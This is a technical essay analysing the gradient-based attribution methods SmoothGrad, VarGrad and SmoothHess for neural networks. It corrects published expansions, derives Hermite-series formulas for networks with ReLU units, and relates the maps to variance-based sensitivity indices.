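If we explain the weighted sum instead of the probability, the score is linear and VarGrad is zero for every feature, so the choice of score determines whether the map is blank. Seo and colleagues assume that the score has passed through a squashing function such as softmax, which turns raw class scores into probabilities. In that setting we should expect VarGrad and gradient maps to share some structure, so a resemblance in practice doesn't contradict the theorem.

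### Does SmoothGrad smooth the gradient?

Smilkov and colleagues introduced SmoothGrad as an approximation to smoothing the gradient with a Gaussian kernel, which replaces the gradient at each point with a weighted average of the gradients around it. Seo and colleagues argue that if this description were right, Theorem 1 should contain a term for the smoothing effect, but they find only the original gradient and a series of higher derivatives.

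That series is the smoothing effect. To see this, we can simplify the factor that multiplies each derivative in Theorem 1. When all the entries of $s$ are even, write $s = 2r$. The Gaussian averages then give

$$\frac{E[\epsilon^{s}]}{s!} = \frac{(\sigma^2/2)^{|r|}}{r!}.$$

If we add up all terms with the same $|r| = p$, the multinomial theorem turns the sum of derivatives into the Laplacian applied $p$ times, divided by $p!$. The whole series becomes

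$$m_i = g + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\Delta g + \frac{1}{2!}\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\right)^2\Delta^2 g + \frac{1}{3!}\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\right)^3\Delta^3 g + \dots$$

This is the standard expansion of Gaussian smoothing. It has the form of the exponential series, so mathematicians abbreviate it as $\exp(\sigma^2\Delta/2)\,g$. If $g$ is the initial temperature at each point of a solid, the same series gives the temperature after heat has spread for a time proportional to $\sigma^2$.

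The first correction, $\sigma^2\Delta g/2$, already smooths $g$ as one would want. The Laplacian is positive where $g$ lies below the average of its surroundings and negative where it lies above, so adding the correction raises dips and lowers peaks. For the ripple $\cos 100x$ from the first section, each Laplacian multiplies the function by −10,000, and the full series multiplies it by $\exp(-5000\sigma^2)$, which is why almost nothing of it remains at $\sigma = 0.05$.

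SmoothGrad makes the map change gradually as the input changes, but it doesn't average neighbouring pixels within one map, so the picture can still look speckled. Seo and colleagues would have been right if they had meant only that the picture need not be smooth, but they explicitly reject the Gaussian-kernel description.

Later work supports that description. In *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020) prove that SmoothGrad equals the gradient of the smoothed score, as stated in the first section. They also show that if the absolute value of the score never exceeds $F$, the SmoothGrad maps of two inputs a distance $r$ apart differ by a vector of length at most $2Fr/\sigma^2$. For a probability, $F = 1$, so with $\sigma = 0.5$ a step of length 0.01 changes the map by at most 0.08. The plain gradient of a network with kinks has no such limit, because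 it jumps at the kinks.

Wang and colleagues also tested this on attacks that slightly alter an image to change the explanation but not the predicted class. They attacked 500 images from each of two smaller datasets and 1,000 from ImageNet. SmoothGrad and a variant with uniformly distributed noise generally resisted the attacks better than plain gradients and Integrated Gradients. One would expect this of a smoothed gradient, but the experiment doesn't show whether the maps identify the right features.

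Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks*, reach the same result using mollification, which smooths a rough function by taking a weighted average of its values near each point. They also show that the random-sampling estimate is correct on average for any number of copies.

Some noise still remains in practice. Zhou, Wang and colleagues trace part of it to noisy copies with impossible colour values, such as a pixel darker than black, in a second paper, *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation* (2024). On 1,000 ImageNet images with the noise level at 20 per cent of the input range, about 12.6 per cent of the noisy pixel values fell outside the valid range. They therefore add less noise to pixels near either end of the range. VarGrad with this noise would add none to a pixel at the very end of the range. By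 the formula with separate noise levels, it would then leave out how the slopes of other pixels depend on that one.

### The covariances missing from Theorem 2

The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus twice the covariance of each pair of terms. In the appendix, Seo and colleagues apply this rule to the Taylor expansion of the slope. Their equation 35 lists the covariances between odd-order and even-order terms, which they correctly show are all zero. It omits the covariances between different terms of the same parity, which can be nonzero. For example, the covariance of $\epsilon$ and $\epsilon^3$ is the average of $\epsilon^4$, which is $3\sigma^4$.

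The omission is easy to check with the slope $g(x) = x + x^3$, which belongs to the score $x^2/2 + x^4/4$. At $x = 0$, the slope at a noisy copy is $\epsilon + \epsilon^3$, and its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\epsilon) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\epsilon, \epsilon^3) + \mathrm{Var}(\epsilon^3) = \sigma^2 + 6\sigma^4 + 15\sigma^6.$$

Theorem 2 with $l = 4$ gives $\sigma^2 + 15\sigma^6$. The remainder can't account for the difference from the true variance, because it involves only the fifth derivative of $g$, which is zero. For the slope $x - x^3$, the middle term of the true variance changes sign, but the theorem gives the same result because it squares every derivative.

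A slope of $\sin x$ is a less artificial test, because a sine stays bounded. At $x = 0$, SmoothGrad is zero by symmetry, so VarGrad equals the average of $\sin^2\epsilon$. Using $\sin^2\epsilon = (1 - \cos 2\epsilon)/2$ and the fact that $\cos 2\epsilon$ averages to $\exp(-2\sigma^2)$, we get

$$v = \frac{1 - \exp(-2\sigma^2)}{2} = \sigma^2 - \sigma^4 + \tfrac{2}{3}\sigma^6 - \dots$$

The series in Theorem 2 is $\sigma^2 + \tfrac{5}{12}\sigma^6 + \dots$, with no term in $\sigma^4$. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the three examples compare as follows:

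| Slope, at $x = 0$ | True VarGrad | Hessian-row formula | Theorem 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\sin x$ | 0.197 | 0.250 | 0.257 |
| $x + x^3$ | 0.859 | 0.250 | 0.484 |
| $x - x^3$ | 0.109 | 0.250 | 0.484 |

For the sine, adding the extra terms of Theorem 2 to the Hessian row makes the estimate slightly worse. At $\sigma = 1$ the theorem's series sums to about 1.49, while the true variance is 0.43. The gradient stays between −1 and 1, so its variance cannot exceed 1. The errors can also affect rankings. For the score $x_1^2/2 + x_1^4/4 + x_2^2/2 - x_2^4/4$ at the origin, Theorem 2 predicts a tie, but VarGrad ranks the first feature far above the second.

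The paper's bounds on the remainder show where the theorem stops being valid. With $l = 2$, its prediction for the sine at $\sigma = 0.5$ is 0.25, and the bounds allow an error of about 0.087, so the true value of 0.197 is within range. The covariance of $\epsilon$ and $\epsilon^3$ is then part of the remainder, which the authors handle properly. With $l = 4$, the prediction is 0.2565 and the bounds allow an error of only about 0.009. The true value is 0.06 away, so the result becomes false when more derivatives are included, although they should make it more accurate.

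The correct expansion up to order $\sigma^4$ is

$$v_i = \sigma^2\sum_j H_{ij}^2 + \sigma^4\left(\frac{1}{2}\sum_{j,k}(\partial_j\partial_k g)^2 + \sum_j H_{ij}\,\partial_j\Delta g\right) + \dots,$$

where $\partial_j$ means the derivative with respect to $x_j$. Theorem 2 has everything except the last sum, which may be negative. None of this affects the main conclusion. Every missing covariance involves derivatives of $g$, never $g$ itself, so the gradient at $x$ still drops out. The Hessian-row formula also survives, because the omission first matters at order $\sigma^4$.

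### An exact formula with the same shape

Theorem 2 has an attractive form, a sum of squares in which each derivative contributes separately. We can keep that form if we replace the derivatives at $x$ with their averages over the noise. With one feature, the exact result for a suitably smooth score is

$$v = \sum_{p=1}^{\infty} \frac{\sigma^{2p}}{p!}\left(E\left[g^{(p)}(x+\epsilon)\right]\right)^2,$$

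where $g^{(p)}$ is the $p$-th derivative of the slope. The general version, with many variables, appears in *Disorder chaos and multiple valleys in spin glasses* (2009), a work on the mathematics of disordered magnets. It rests on Hermite polynomials, which are combinations of powers with no covariance between them. In place of $\epsilon^3$, for example, they use $\epsilon^3 - 3\sigma^2\epsilon$, whose covariance with $\epsilon$ is $3\sigma^4 - 3\sigma^4 = 0$. The cross terms that Seo and colleagues overlooked are then truly absent.

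The formula gives the right answer for the sine. At $x = 0$, the averaged odd derivatives of $\sin x$ are $\pm\exp(-\sigma^2/2)$ and the averaged even derivatives are zero. For $\sigma = 0.5$, the first term is 0.1947 and the third is 0.0020, which add up to the true value of 0.1967.

Since every term is a square, any selection of terms gives a lower bound on the variance. Keeping only the first derivatives of the slope, in the version with many features, gives

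$$\sigma^2\sum_j \left(E[H_{ij}(x+\epsilon)]\right)^2 \;\le\; v_i \;\le\; \sigma^2\sum_j E\left[H_{ij}(x+\epsilon)^2\right].$$

The upper bound is the Poincaré inequality for Gaussian noise, one of a family of bounds that *Variance Bounds* (Deslandes and Houdré, 2024) revisits for functions of independent random variables. The two bounds differ only in whether one averages the second derivatives before or after squaring them. For the sine they are 0.195 and 0.201, so VarGrad very nearly measures average curvature over the noisy neighbourhood. This interpretation is safer than one based on the Hessian at the original input, because it allows for noise large enough that the curvature varies across the neighbourhood.

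### How small the noise has to be

Engineers who track moving objects use the same expansion to estimate how uncertainty passes through a nonlinear formula. In *On Nonlinear Transformations of Gaussian Distributions*, Hendeby and Gustafsson compare a version that uses only first derivatives with one that adds second derivatives. Their rule of thumb is that the first version works when the function is almost linear or the noise is small. In one of their examples, the sum of the squares of two standard Gaussian variables, the true variance is 4 but the first-derivative formula gives 0.

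The score $f(x) = x_3(x_1^2 + x_2^2)$ has the same problem. Its slope for $x_3$ is $x_1^2 + x_2^2$. At the origin with $\sigma = 1$, the VarGrad value for $x_3$ is 4, although row 3 of the Hessian contains only zeros. Adding the second derivatives of the slope corrects the error exactly, as Hendeby and Gustafsson find for every quadratic function. When the slope is not quadratic, the variance also involves the covariance of first- and third-order terms, which their second-derivative formula omits too.

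Fine detail in the score causes more serious trouble. The ripple example, $f(x) = \sin x + 0.01\sin 100x$, has a second derivative of zero at $x = 0$, so the Hessian-row formula predicts a VarGrad value of zero. At $\sigma = 0.05$, the true value is 0.5, but the term of order $\sigma^4$ is about 313. Later terms grow even larger before they shrink, and the positive and negative terms almost cancel. This happens because the noise moves the input across most of one period of the ripple, while a Taylor expansion works best over distances where the slope changes little. The exact bounds are also too loose to help much here, since they place VarGrad between 0 and 12.5.

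The SmoothGrad series may not converge. For example, the squashing function $f(x) = \arctan x$ has slope $1/(1+x^2)$. At $x = 0$ with $\sigma = 0.5$, the first six partial sums of the series are 1, 0.75, 0.94, 0.70, 1.11 and 0.19, and the swings keep growing. The true average slope is 0.843. Theorem 1 remains correct because it stops at a fixed order and includes a remainder, but keeping more terms eventually makes the approximation worse. Gaussian smoothing is still well defined in this case, which is another reason to describe SmoothGrad as Gaussian smoothing rather than by the series.

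### The conjecture about higher derivatives

Seo and colleagues computed SmoothGrad and VarGrad maps for an Inception v3 network with 50 noisy copies and a noise level of 0.025. The maps looked better to them than plain gradient maps and comparable to those of four other gradient-based methods, and the VarGrad maps were particularly sparse. Based on these visual results and the fact that both methods involve higher derivatives of the score, they "cautiously" conjectured that these derivatives may be correlated with explanations that satisfy sensible axioms.

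There is little evidence for the conjecture that higher derivatives track importance in general. Sample maps can look good without identifying the features the network uses. SmoothGrad lends the conjecture little support, because it combines higher derivatives in exactly the way that produces a local average, so smoothing alone could account for the better pictures. VarGrad is the stronger case because it contains only higher derivatives. But it ignores linear effects of any size, which is hard to reconcile with the conjecture.

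The authors admit that they could not test their formulas directly, because the number of derivatives grows too quickly with their order. The slope for a single feature of a 224 by 224 colour image has about 11 billion distinct second derivatives, and an exact sum would need all of them for each feature. They call the series numerically intractable and offer it as a basis for theoretical discussion.

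The first term is much easier to estimate than the full series. Let $z$ be a list of random signs, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. Entry $i$ of the Hessian's product with $z$ is $\sum_j H_{ij}z_j$, and the expected value of its square is $\sum_j H_{ij}^2$, so averaging the square over many random lists estimates this sum. Automatic differentiation can compute each product in a small multiple of the time one gradient takes, without building the Hessian. Comparing the averaged squares with a VarGrad map would show how much of the map the curvature at the original input explains.

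A cruder check, which requires no second derivatives, is to halve the noise level. If the Hessian-row formula holds, this should divide every VarGrad value by four. For the sine, halving $\sigma$ from 0.5 to 0.25 lowers the value from 0.197 to 0.059, a factor of 3.3, so the formula is roughly right. For the ripple, halving $\sigma$ from 0.05 to 0.025 lowers the value only from 0.500 to 0.498.

Both conclusions appear in later literature despite these limits. Adebayo and colleagues repeat in an appendix that VarGrad is independent of the gradient. The survey *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports both that finding and the claim that SmoothGrad doesn't smooth, without noting that only one of them is correct.

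Seo and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that most modern networks have kinks, and they justify using Taylor's theorem by noting that networks can approximate smooth functions. But a network that approximates a smooth function can still have kinks. In a ReLU network that outputs a raw class score, the second derivatives are zero everywhere except at the kinks, so the Hessian-row formula predicts a VarGrad map of zeros at almost every input.

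## Why networks with ReLU units need a different expansion

For a ReLU network that outputs a raw class score, the Taylor series from the previous section gives a VarGrad value of zero at almost every input. This is wrong because noisy copies of the input land on different linear pieces of the network, which have different slopes. An expansion that uses the derivatives of the smoothed score, rather than those of the score itself, gives the correct value.

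### A single ReLU unit

The score $f(x) = \max(0, x)$ has slope 0 for negative inputs and slope 1 for positive ones. A noisy copy $x + \epsilon$ is positive with probability $p = \Phi(x/\sigma)$, where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is less than $t$. With very many copies, SmoothGrad is therefore $p$. Since 0 and 1 are their own squares, SmoothGrad-Squared is also $p$, and VarGrad is $p - p^2 = p(1-p)$.

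| Input | Slope at the input | SmoothGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared | VarGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-\sigma$ | 0 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| 0 | undefined | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| $\sigma$ | 1 | 0.84 | 0.13 |
| $2\sigma$ | 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| $3\sigma$ | 1 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

The Taylor series gives zero in every row except the second, where it doesn't exist. Seo and colleagues' theorem assumes continuous derivatives, and the kink breaks that assumption, so these results don't contradict the theorem. They also assume a final softmax, which makes the higher derivatives nonzero. But the series then includes only the curvature of the softmax within one piece and still leaves out the jumps in slope between pieces.

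### The footnote about smooth approximations

In a footnote defending their use of Taylor's theorem, Seo and colleagues suggest getting around the kinks by applying the theorem to a smooth function that the network resembles.

This works if the slopes of the two functions are close. If their slopes for a feature never differ by more than $\eta$, the square roots of their VarGrad values differ by at most $\eta$. For example, if we approximate $\sin x$ with straight segments of width $h$ that meet on the curve, their values are within $h^2/8$ of the sine's and their slopes within $h/2$. As $h$ shrinks, the VarGrad value for the segments approaches that for the sine, even though the segments' second derivative is always zero.

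However, two functions can be close in value but not in slope. A ReLU network can produce a sawtooth 0.001 high whose slope alternates between 1 and −1. Adding it to a constant score changes no value by more than 0.001, but if the noise is much wider than the teeth, VarGrad rises from 0 to about 1. Image classifiers may well resemble the sawtooth more than the finely drawn sine, since Smilkov and colleagues saw derivatives fluctuate strongly between images that look identical.

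Training doesn't reliably match higher derivatives either. *Expressive Power of Deep Networks on Manifolds* (2025) describes experiments with networks that combine ordinary ReLU layers with one layer that raises the ReLU's output to the fifth power. In theory, these networks can match the second derivatives of a smooth target, but after training they did not show the expected convergence, wherever the smoother layer was placed.

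### Averaging before differentiating

The exact formula in the previous section averages the derivatives of the slope over the noise, and for a ReLU network these averages are all zero. Averaging the slope first and then differentiating avoids this. For the single ReLU, the averaged slope is $\Phi(x/\sigma)$, which is smooth and has nonzero derivatives of every order.

To derive the formula for one feature, write the noise as $\epsilon = \sigma z$, where $z$ is a standard Gaussian variable, and let $m(x)$ be the average of the slope $g(x + \sigma z)$. The first three Hermite polynomials after the constant are $z$, $z^2 - 1$ and $z^3 - 3z$. Write $He_k(z)$ for the $k$-th. The slope at a noisy copy is then

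$$g(x+\sigma z) = m(x) + \sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{c_k}{k!}He_k(z), \qquad c_k = E\left[g(x+\sigma z)\,He_k(z)\right].$$

A short primer in *On the Approximation Accuracy of Gaussian Variational Inference* (2023) gives the average of $He_j(z)\,He_k(z)$ as zero when $j \ne k$ and $k!$ when $j = k$. The variance therefore has no cross terms and equals the sum of $c_k^2/k!$.

It remains to express $c_k$ as a derivative. The average $m(x)$ is an integral of $g$ against a Gaussian density centred at $x$. When we differentiate it with respect to $x$, the derivative acts on the density and not on $g$. Differentiating the density $k$ times multiplies it by $He_k(z)/\sigma^k$, so $c_k = \sigma^k m^{(k)}(x)$. With many features, the same argument gives

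$$v_i = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{\sigma^{2k}}{k!}\sum_{j_1,\dots,j_k}\left(\frac{\partial^k m_i}{\partial x_{j_1}\cdots\partial x_{j_k}}\right)^2,$$

where $m_i$ is the SmoothGrad value for very many copies, regarded as a function of the input.

The derivation never differentiates $g$, so the slope may jump. It only needs the average of $g^2$ to be finite, because every function of Gaussian variables with that property has a Hermite expansion, as *On the Log Determinant of Sample Correlation Matrices under Gaussianity* (2026) explains. A ReLU network with finitely many units has finitely many pieces, so its slopes are bounded and the average is finite. *Para-Gaussian Approximations of Random Deep Neural Networks* (2026) moves derivatives onto the Gaussian density in the same way to get bounds that depend only on a function's largest value, not on its derivatives.

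*Disorder chaos and multiple valleys in spin glasses* proves the identity for smooth functions without Hermite polynomials. In our terms, the proof considers the average product $\psi(u)$ of the slopes at two noisy copies of the input whose noise has correlation $u$. The copies are independent at $u = 0$ and identical at $u = 1$, so $\psi(0)$ is the squared SmoothGrad value, $\psi(1)$ is the SmoothGrad-Squared value, and VarGrad is $\psi(1) - \psi(0)$. All the derivatives of $\psi$ are non-negative, so it is a power series with non-negative coefficients, and these are the terms of the sum above.

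The sine, which we checked at one point in the previous section, now works at every point and noise level. If the slope is $\sin x$, then $m(x) = e^{-\sigma^2/2}\sin x$. The squared derivatives alternate between $e^{-\sigma^2}\cos^2 x$ for odd $k$ and $e^{-\sigma^2}\sin^2 x$ for even $k$, and the series adds up to

$$e^{-\sigma^2}\left[\cos^2 x\,\sinh\sigma^2 + \sin^2 x\,(\cosh\sigma^2 - 1)\right] = \frac{1 - e^{-2\sigma^2}\cos 2x}{2} - e^{-\sigma^2}\sin^2 x.$$

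The right-hand side is the average of the squared slope minus the square of its average, which is VarGrad by definition.

For the ReLU at its kink, the series is

$$v = \frac{1}{2\pi}\left(1 + \frac{1}{6} + \frac{3}{40} + \dots\right) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\cdot\frac{\pi}{2} = \frac14,$$

in agreement with $p(1-p)$. The sum converges slowly because the slope jumps. At $x = \sigma$, the first eleven orders add up to only 0.111 of the true 0.133. The formula is therefore better for understanding VarGrad than for computing it.

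The lower bound from the previous section still holds if we take the second derivatives from the smoothed score. The upper bound fails because it uses the average squared second derivatives of the original score, and so would imply that VarGrad is zero.

### Differences between pieces

For a ReLU network that outputs a raw class score, we can also write VarGrad without any derivatives. Suppose a noisy copy lands on piece $r$ with probability $\pi_r$, and the slope for feature $i$ on that piece is $a_{r,i}$. Then

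$$v_i = \frac12\sum_{r,s}\pi_r\pi_s\,(a_{r,i} - a_{s,i})^2.$$

VarGrad is thus half the average squared difference between the slopes at two independently chosen noisy copies of the input. It is large when the noise reaches pieces with very different slopes, but it can be small even when the noise reaches many pieces, if their slopes barely differ.

*On variation of gradients of deep neural networks* (2018) uses the difference in gradient between two neighbouring pieces in place of the second derivative. It finds the largest differences across kinks from the layer with the fewest units. VarGrad also compares pieces that don't touch, so changes across several kinks can add up or cancel.

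The formula shows that VarGrad is independent of the gradient only in a limited sense for these networks. Adding a linear term doesn't change VarGrad, because the differences in slope between pieces stay the same. Any other change to the slopes can change it, including a change to the slope on the piece that contains the input.

VarGrad and the gradient can rank the inputs the same way, as they do for logistic regression. For a single unit with many inputs, $f(x) = \max(0, w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d + b)$, VarGrad is $w_i^2\,p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the unit is on after noise is added. If the unit is on at the original input, the size of the gradient is $|w_i|$, so both methods give the same ranking.

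### How the noise level selects the pieces

The noise level determines which kinks affect the map. The score $f(x) = \max(0, x_1) + 3\max(0, x_2)$ has two, one for each feature. At the input $(0.1, 1)$, the first kink is 0.1 away and the second is 1 away, and the gradient is $(1, 3)$. The three maps are:

| Noise level | SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad-Squared | VarGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.84, 3.00) | (0.84, 9.00) | (0.13, 0.00) |
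| 0.5 | (0.58, 2.93) | (0.58, 8.80) | (0.24, 0.20) |
| 1 | (0.54, 2.52) | (0.54, 7.57) | (0.25, 1.20) |

SmoothGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared rank the second feature first at every $\sigma$. VarGrad ranks it last until $\sigma$ is large enough that the noisy inputs often cross the feature's kink. VarGrad's ranking can therefore change with $\sigma$ even when the rankings from the other two methods don't.

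Kinks also break the rule that halving a small $\sigma$ divides VarGrad by four. For a single ReLU with the input exactly on the kink, VarGrad is 0.25 at every noise level. If the input is one standard deviation of the noise away from the kink, halving $\sigma$ divides VarGrad by six.

A noisy copy of an image with $d$ pixel values typically lies about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ from the original, where $\sigma$ is the noise level. *SmoothHess* (Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses a noise level of about $r/\sqrt{d}$ to study a neighbourhood of radius $r$. For an MNIST digit, which has 784 pixels, a radius of 1 requires a noise level of about 0.036. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the 10 to 20 per cent noise that Smilkov and colleagues recommend corresponds to a radius of 2.8 to 5.6. At that distance, VarGrad may reveal little about the piece that contains the original image.

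Some of the linear pieces of the network that VarGrad describes may be irrelevant to real images. Zhou and colleagues found impossible pixel values in the noisy copies of every image they tested, and VarGrad counts the slopes at such copies like any others.

*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) proves that in sufficiently wide networks with random weights, the gradient changes negligibly within a large ball around the input. If the noise stays inside that ball, VarGrad would be small compared with the squared gradient. However, the proof requires layers far wider than those of real networks and doesn't cover trained networks.

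### Signed second derivatives from the same samples

VarGrad discards information that its samples contain. Besides the slopes, a program that computes VarGrad has the noise that produced them, and the covariance between the two reveals the Hessian of the smoothed score, including its signs. Stein's lemma, the case $k = 1$ of the argument above, gives

$$\bar H_{ij} = \frac{\partial m_i}{\partial x_j} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,E\left[\epsilon_j\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x+\epsilon)\right].$$

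$\bar H_{ij}$ is positive if the slope for feature $i$ tends to be higher when the noise raises feature $j$. For the single ReLU, the covariance is $\sigma\varphi(x/\sigma)$, where $\varphi$ is the standard Gaussian density, so the smoothed second derivative is $\varphi(x/\sigma)/\sigma$. This is the probability density of the noise at the kink, which also appears in *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning* (2026). Averaging the network's own second derivatives over the same copies would give zero.

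The score $x_1x_2$ has $\bar H_{12} = 1$ and the score $-x_1x_2$ has $\bar H_{12} = -1$, although their VarGrad maps are identical. The sign of $\bar H_{12}$ shows whether raising one feature makes the slope for the other rise or fall. It is different from the direction of a feature's influence, which is the sign of $m_i$.

The covariances also give the first term of VarGrad's expansion, $\sigma^2\sum_j\bar H_{ij}^2$, which is the part of the slope's variance that the best linear prediction from the noise accounts for. For the single ReLU, this term is 64 per cent of VarGrad at the kink and 44 per cent one standard deviation away. The rest comes from changes in the slope that are not linear in the noise.

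Estimating each $\bar H_{ij}$ takes many samples. After we subtract the average slope, its sampling error is roughly $\sqrt{v_i/n}/\sigma$. Because the first term cannot exceed $v_i$, the typical size of an entry in row $i$ is at most $\sqrt{v_i/d}/\sigma$. For a 224 by 224 colour image and 50 copies, the error is at least about 55 times the typical entry. Fifty copies may be enough for a readable VarGrad map, but they are far too few to estimate individual second derivatives unless a few entries dominate the row.

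Using noise in pairs, $\epsilon$ and $-\epsilon$, removes the average slope exactly. *Variance Stable Gaussian Smoothing Estimator for Arbitrary High-order Derivatives* (2026) uses such pairs to estimate the Laplacian from function values, but notes that the pairs generally leave some unwanted lower-order terms in estimates of higher derivatives.

### SmoothHess and its experiments

SmoothHess estimates the full Hessian in this way. Earlier versions of Stein's lemma for gradients required a continuously differentiable function, which ruled out ReLU networks. Torop and colleagues prove that the covariance equals the Hessian of the smoothed score for any function whose slope is bounded. Their algorithm multiplies each noise vector by the corresponding gradient to get a $d$ by $d$ matrix, averages the matrices, divides by $\sigma^2$ and makes the result symmetric. It uses only the gradients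 that SmoothGrad already computes. They also prove that the number of copies needed for a given overall error grows at most in proportion to $d$.

The main alternative is to replace every ReLU with SoftPlus, a smooth curve of similar shape, and differentiate the altered network. To compare this with SmoothHess, Torop and colleagues trained a ReLU network on two features with the target $Kx_1x_2$, where $K$ is 5, 3, 12 and −10 in the four quadrants. The average interaction at the origin is 2.5. SmoothHess gave about 2.5 at all but the smallest noise levels, while the SoftPlus version came close to this average only in a narrow range of settings.

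If the network in this example fits the target exactly, VarGrad for $x_1$ at the origin is about $68\sigma^2$. The first term of the expansion accounts for only 31 per cent of it because interactions of 12 and −10 largely cancel in SmoothHess, just as slopes of opposite sign cancel in SmoothGrad.

A second experiment tested whether the second derivatives help predict the network's output. For each test image, the researchers built a quadratic approximation from SmoothGrad and SmoothHess and measured its mean squared error at random points within a ball around the image. They used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (a similar set of clothing images) and CIFAR-10, with two outputs per network and three radii. The combination had the lowest error in all 18 cases, although they tried only three noise levels for it and more than 100 settings for SoftPlus. For the CIFAR-10 class score, the errors were:

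| Approximation | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.30 | 1.2 | 5.0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.013 | 0.086 | 0.49 |
| SoftPlus gradient and Hessian | 0.0021 | 0.033 | 0.25 |
| SmoothGrad and SmoothHess | 0.00098 | 0.022 | 0.12 |

Adding SmoothHess cut SmoothGrad's error by a factor of about 4 to 13. VarGrad could not replace SmoothHess, because a quadratic approximation needs the sign of each second derivative. However, the reduction in error applies to small neighbourhoods, and the noise levels were well below those usual for SmoothGrad maps.

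The gain was smaller when the researchers used the approximations to alter images so that the network would misclassify them. On CIFAR-10, changes of size 0.2 designed with SmoothHess left 38.5 per cent of predictions correct, compared with 42 per cent for SmoothGrad alone. SmoothHess did at least as well as every other method in 14 of 15 settings. The exception was the largest change on CIFAR-10, where SmoothGrad alone left no predictions correct and SmoothHess left 4.5 per cent. Torop and colleagues suggest that the network may be too complex over such distances for second derivatives to help.

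The SmoothHess paper also applies its method to a network that predicts lung function from breathing tests interrupted by coughing. In one recording, the strongest interactions with the first half-second fell where a cough had flattened the curve. This is plausible, but the paper shows only two recordings and has no correct answer to compare them with.

The method's main limitation is the size of the full table, which would have about $10^{10}$ entries for an ImageNet image. Torop and colleagues suggest estimating only its main directions. Studying one feature's VarGrad value requires only a single row, which has $d$ entries.

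Later work on interactions has not always adopted SmoothHess. *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis* (2025) mentions it as a possible alternative for computing its second derivatives. In *H-Sets*, Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues (2026) instead replace the ReLU with a smoother function. They chose one other than SoftPlus because they found that SoftPlus produced noisy interaction patterns. They use the Hessian to find groups of pixels that act together, then score each group by another method. They count a pair of pixels only if its second derivative exceeds a chosen threshold, which excludes strongly negative interactions. The final scores are also never negative.

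## What the maps can say about importance and direction

A feature with a SmoothGrad-Squared value near zero hardly affects the score at the chosen noise level. A VarGrad value near zero means only that the feature's slope barely changes under the noise, so the feature may still have a large effect. Neither map shows the direction of a feature's influence, but combining either with the signed SmoothGrad map gives an upper bound on how often the slope's sign is opposite to that of its average.

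### Importance as a share of the variance

Sensitivity analysis, the engineering field that produced the Morris method, often measures importance by variance. When we add noise to every feature, the score varies across the noisy copies of the input, and a feature's importance is how much of that variance comes from it.

The first-order effect $V_i$ is the variance in the score due to the noise in feature $i$ alone. To find it, we fix the noise in feature $i$, average the score over the noise in all other features, and take the variance of this average as the noise in feature $i$ varies. The total effect $T_i$ also includes the variance from every interaction that involves feature $i$. It equals half the average squared change in the score when we redraw the noise in feature $i$ and keep the rest. Dividing either effect by the variance of the score gives a Sobol' index.

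Both definitions assume independent inputs. Neighbouring pixels of a photograph are strongly correlated, but the noise added to them is independent, so the definitions apply to noisy copies of any input.

For the three-feature score $x_1x_2 + 3x_3$ at $(2, -1, 0)$, the score at a noisy copy is

$$-2 - \epsilon_1 + 2\epsilon_2 + 3\epsilon_3 + \epsilon_1\epsilon_2.$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$, the three single-feature terms have variances 0.25, 1 and 2.25, and the product $\epsilon_1\epsilon_2$ has variance $\sigma^4 = 0.0625$. The first-order effect of $x_1$ is therefore 0.25 and its total effect is 0.3125. The maps give the same two numbers once we multiply them by $\sigma^2$:

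| Feature | $\sigma^2 m_i^2$ | First-order effect | Total effect | $\sigma^2 q_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.3125 | 0.3125 |
| $x_2$ | 1 | 1 | 1.0625 | 1.0625 |
| $x_3$ | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

The total effects add up to 3.625, slightly more than the score's variance of 3.5625, because the interaction counts towards both $x_1$ and $x_2$.

### Bounds from the three maps

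In general the maps give bounds, not exact values:

$$\sigma^2 m_i^2 \;\le\; V_i \;\le\; T_i \;\le\; \sigma^2 q_i.$$

To derive them, we apply the Hermite expansion from the previous section to the score instead of its slope. Each term is a product of Hermite polynomials, one per feature, with orders $k = (k_1, \dots, k_d)$. Order 0 means that the term doesn't involve that feature. Different terms have no covariance, so each adds its own variance $w_k \ge 0$ to the variance of the score. Then

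$$V_i = \sum_{\text{only } k_i \ge 1} w_k, \qquad T_i = \sum_{k_i \ge 1} w_k, \qquad \sigma^2 q_i = \sum_k k_i\,w_k,$$

and $\sigma^2 m_i^2$ is the single $w_k$ with $k_i = 1$ and every other order zero. The factor $k_i$ appears because the derivative of $He_k(z)$ is $k\,He_{k-1}(z)$. The lower bound is one of the terms in $V_i$, the terms in $V_i$ are among those in $T_i$, and $\sigma^2 q_i$ counts every term in $T_i$ at least once.

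The outer bounds differ by $\sigma^2 q_i - \sigma^2 m_i^2 = \sigma^2 v_i$, which is VarGrad multiplied by $\sigma^2$. The upper bound is exact when the score is linear in feature $i$ for any fixed values of the other features, as in the example. For a single ReLU with its input at the kink, the variance of the score is about $0.34\sigma^2$, between the bounds of $0.25\sigma^2$ and $0.5\sigma^2$.

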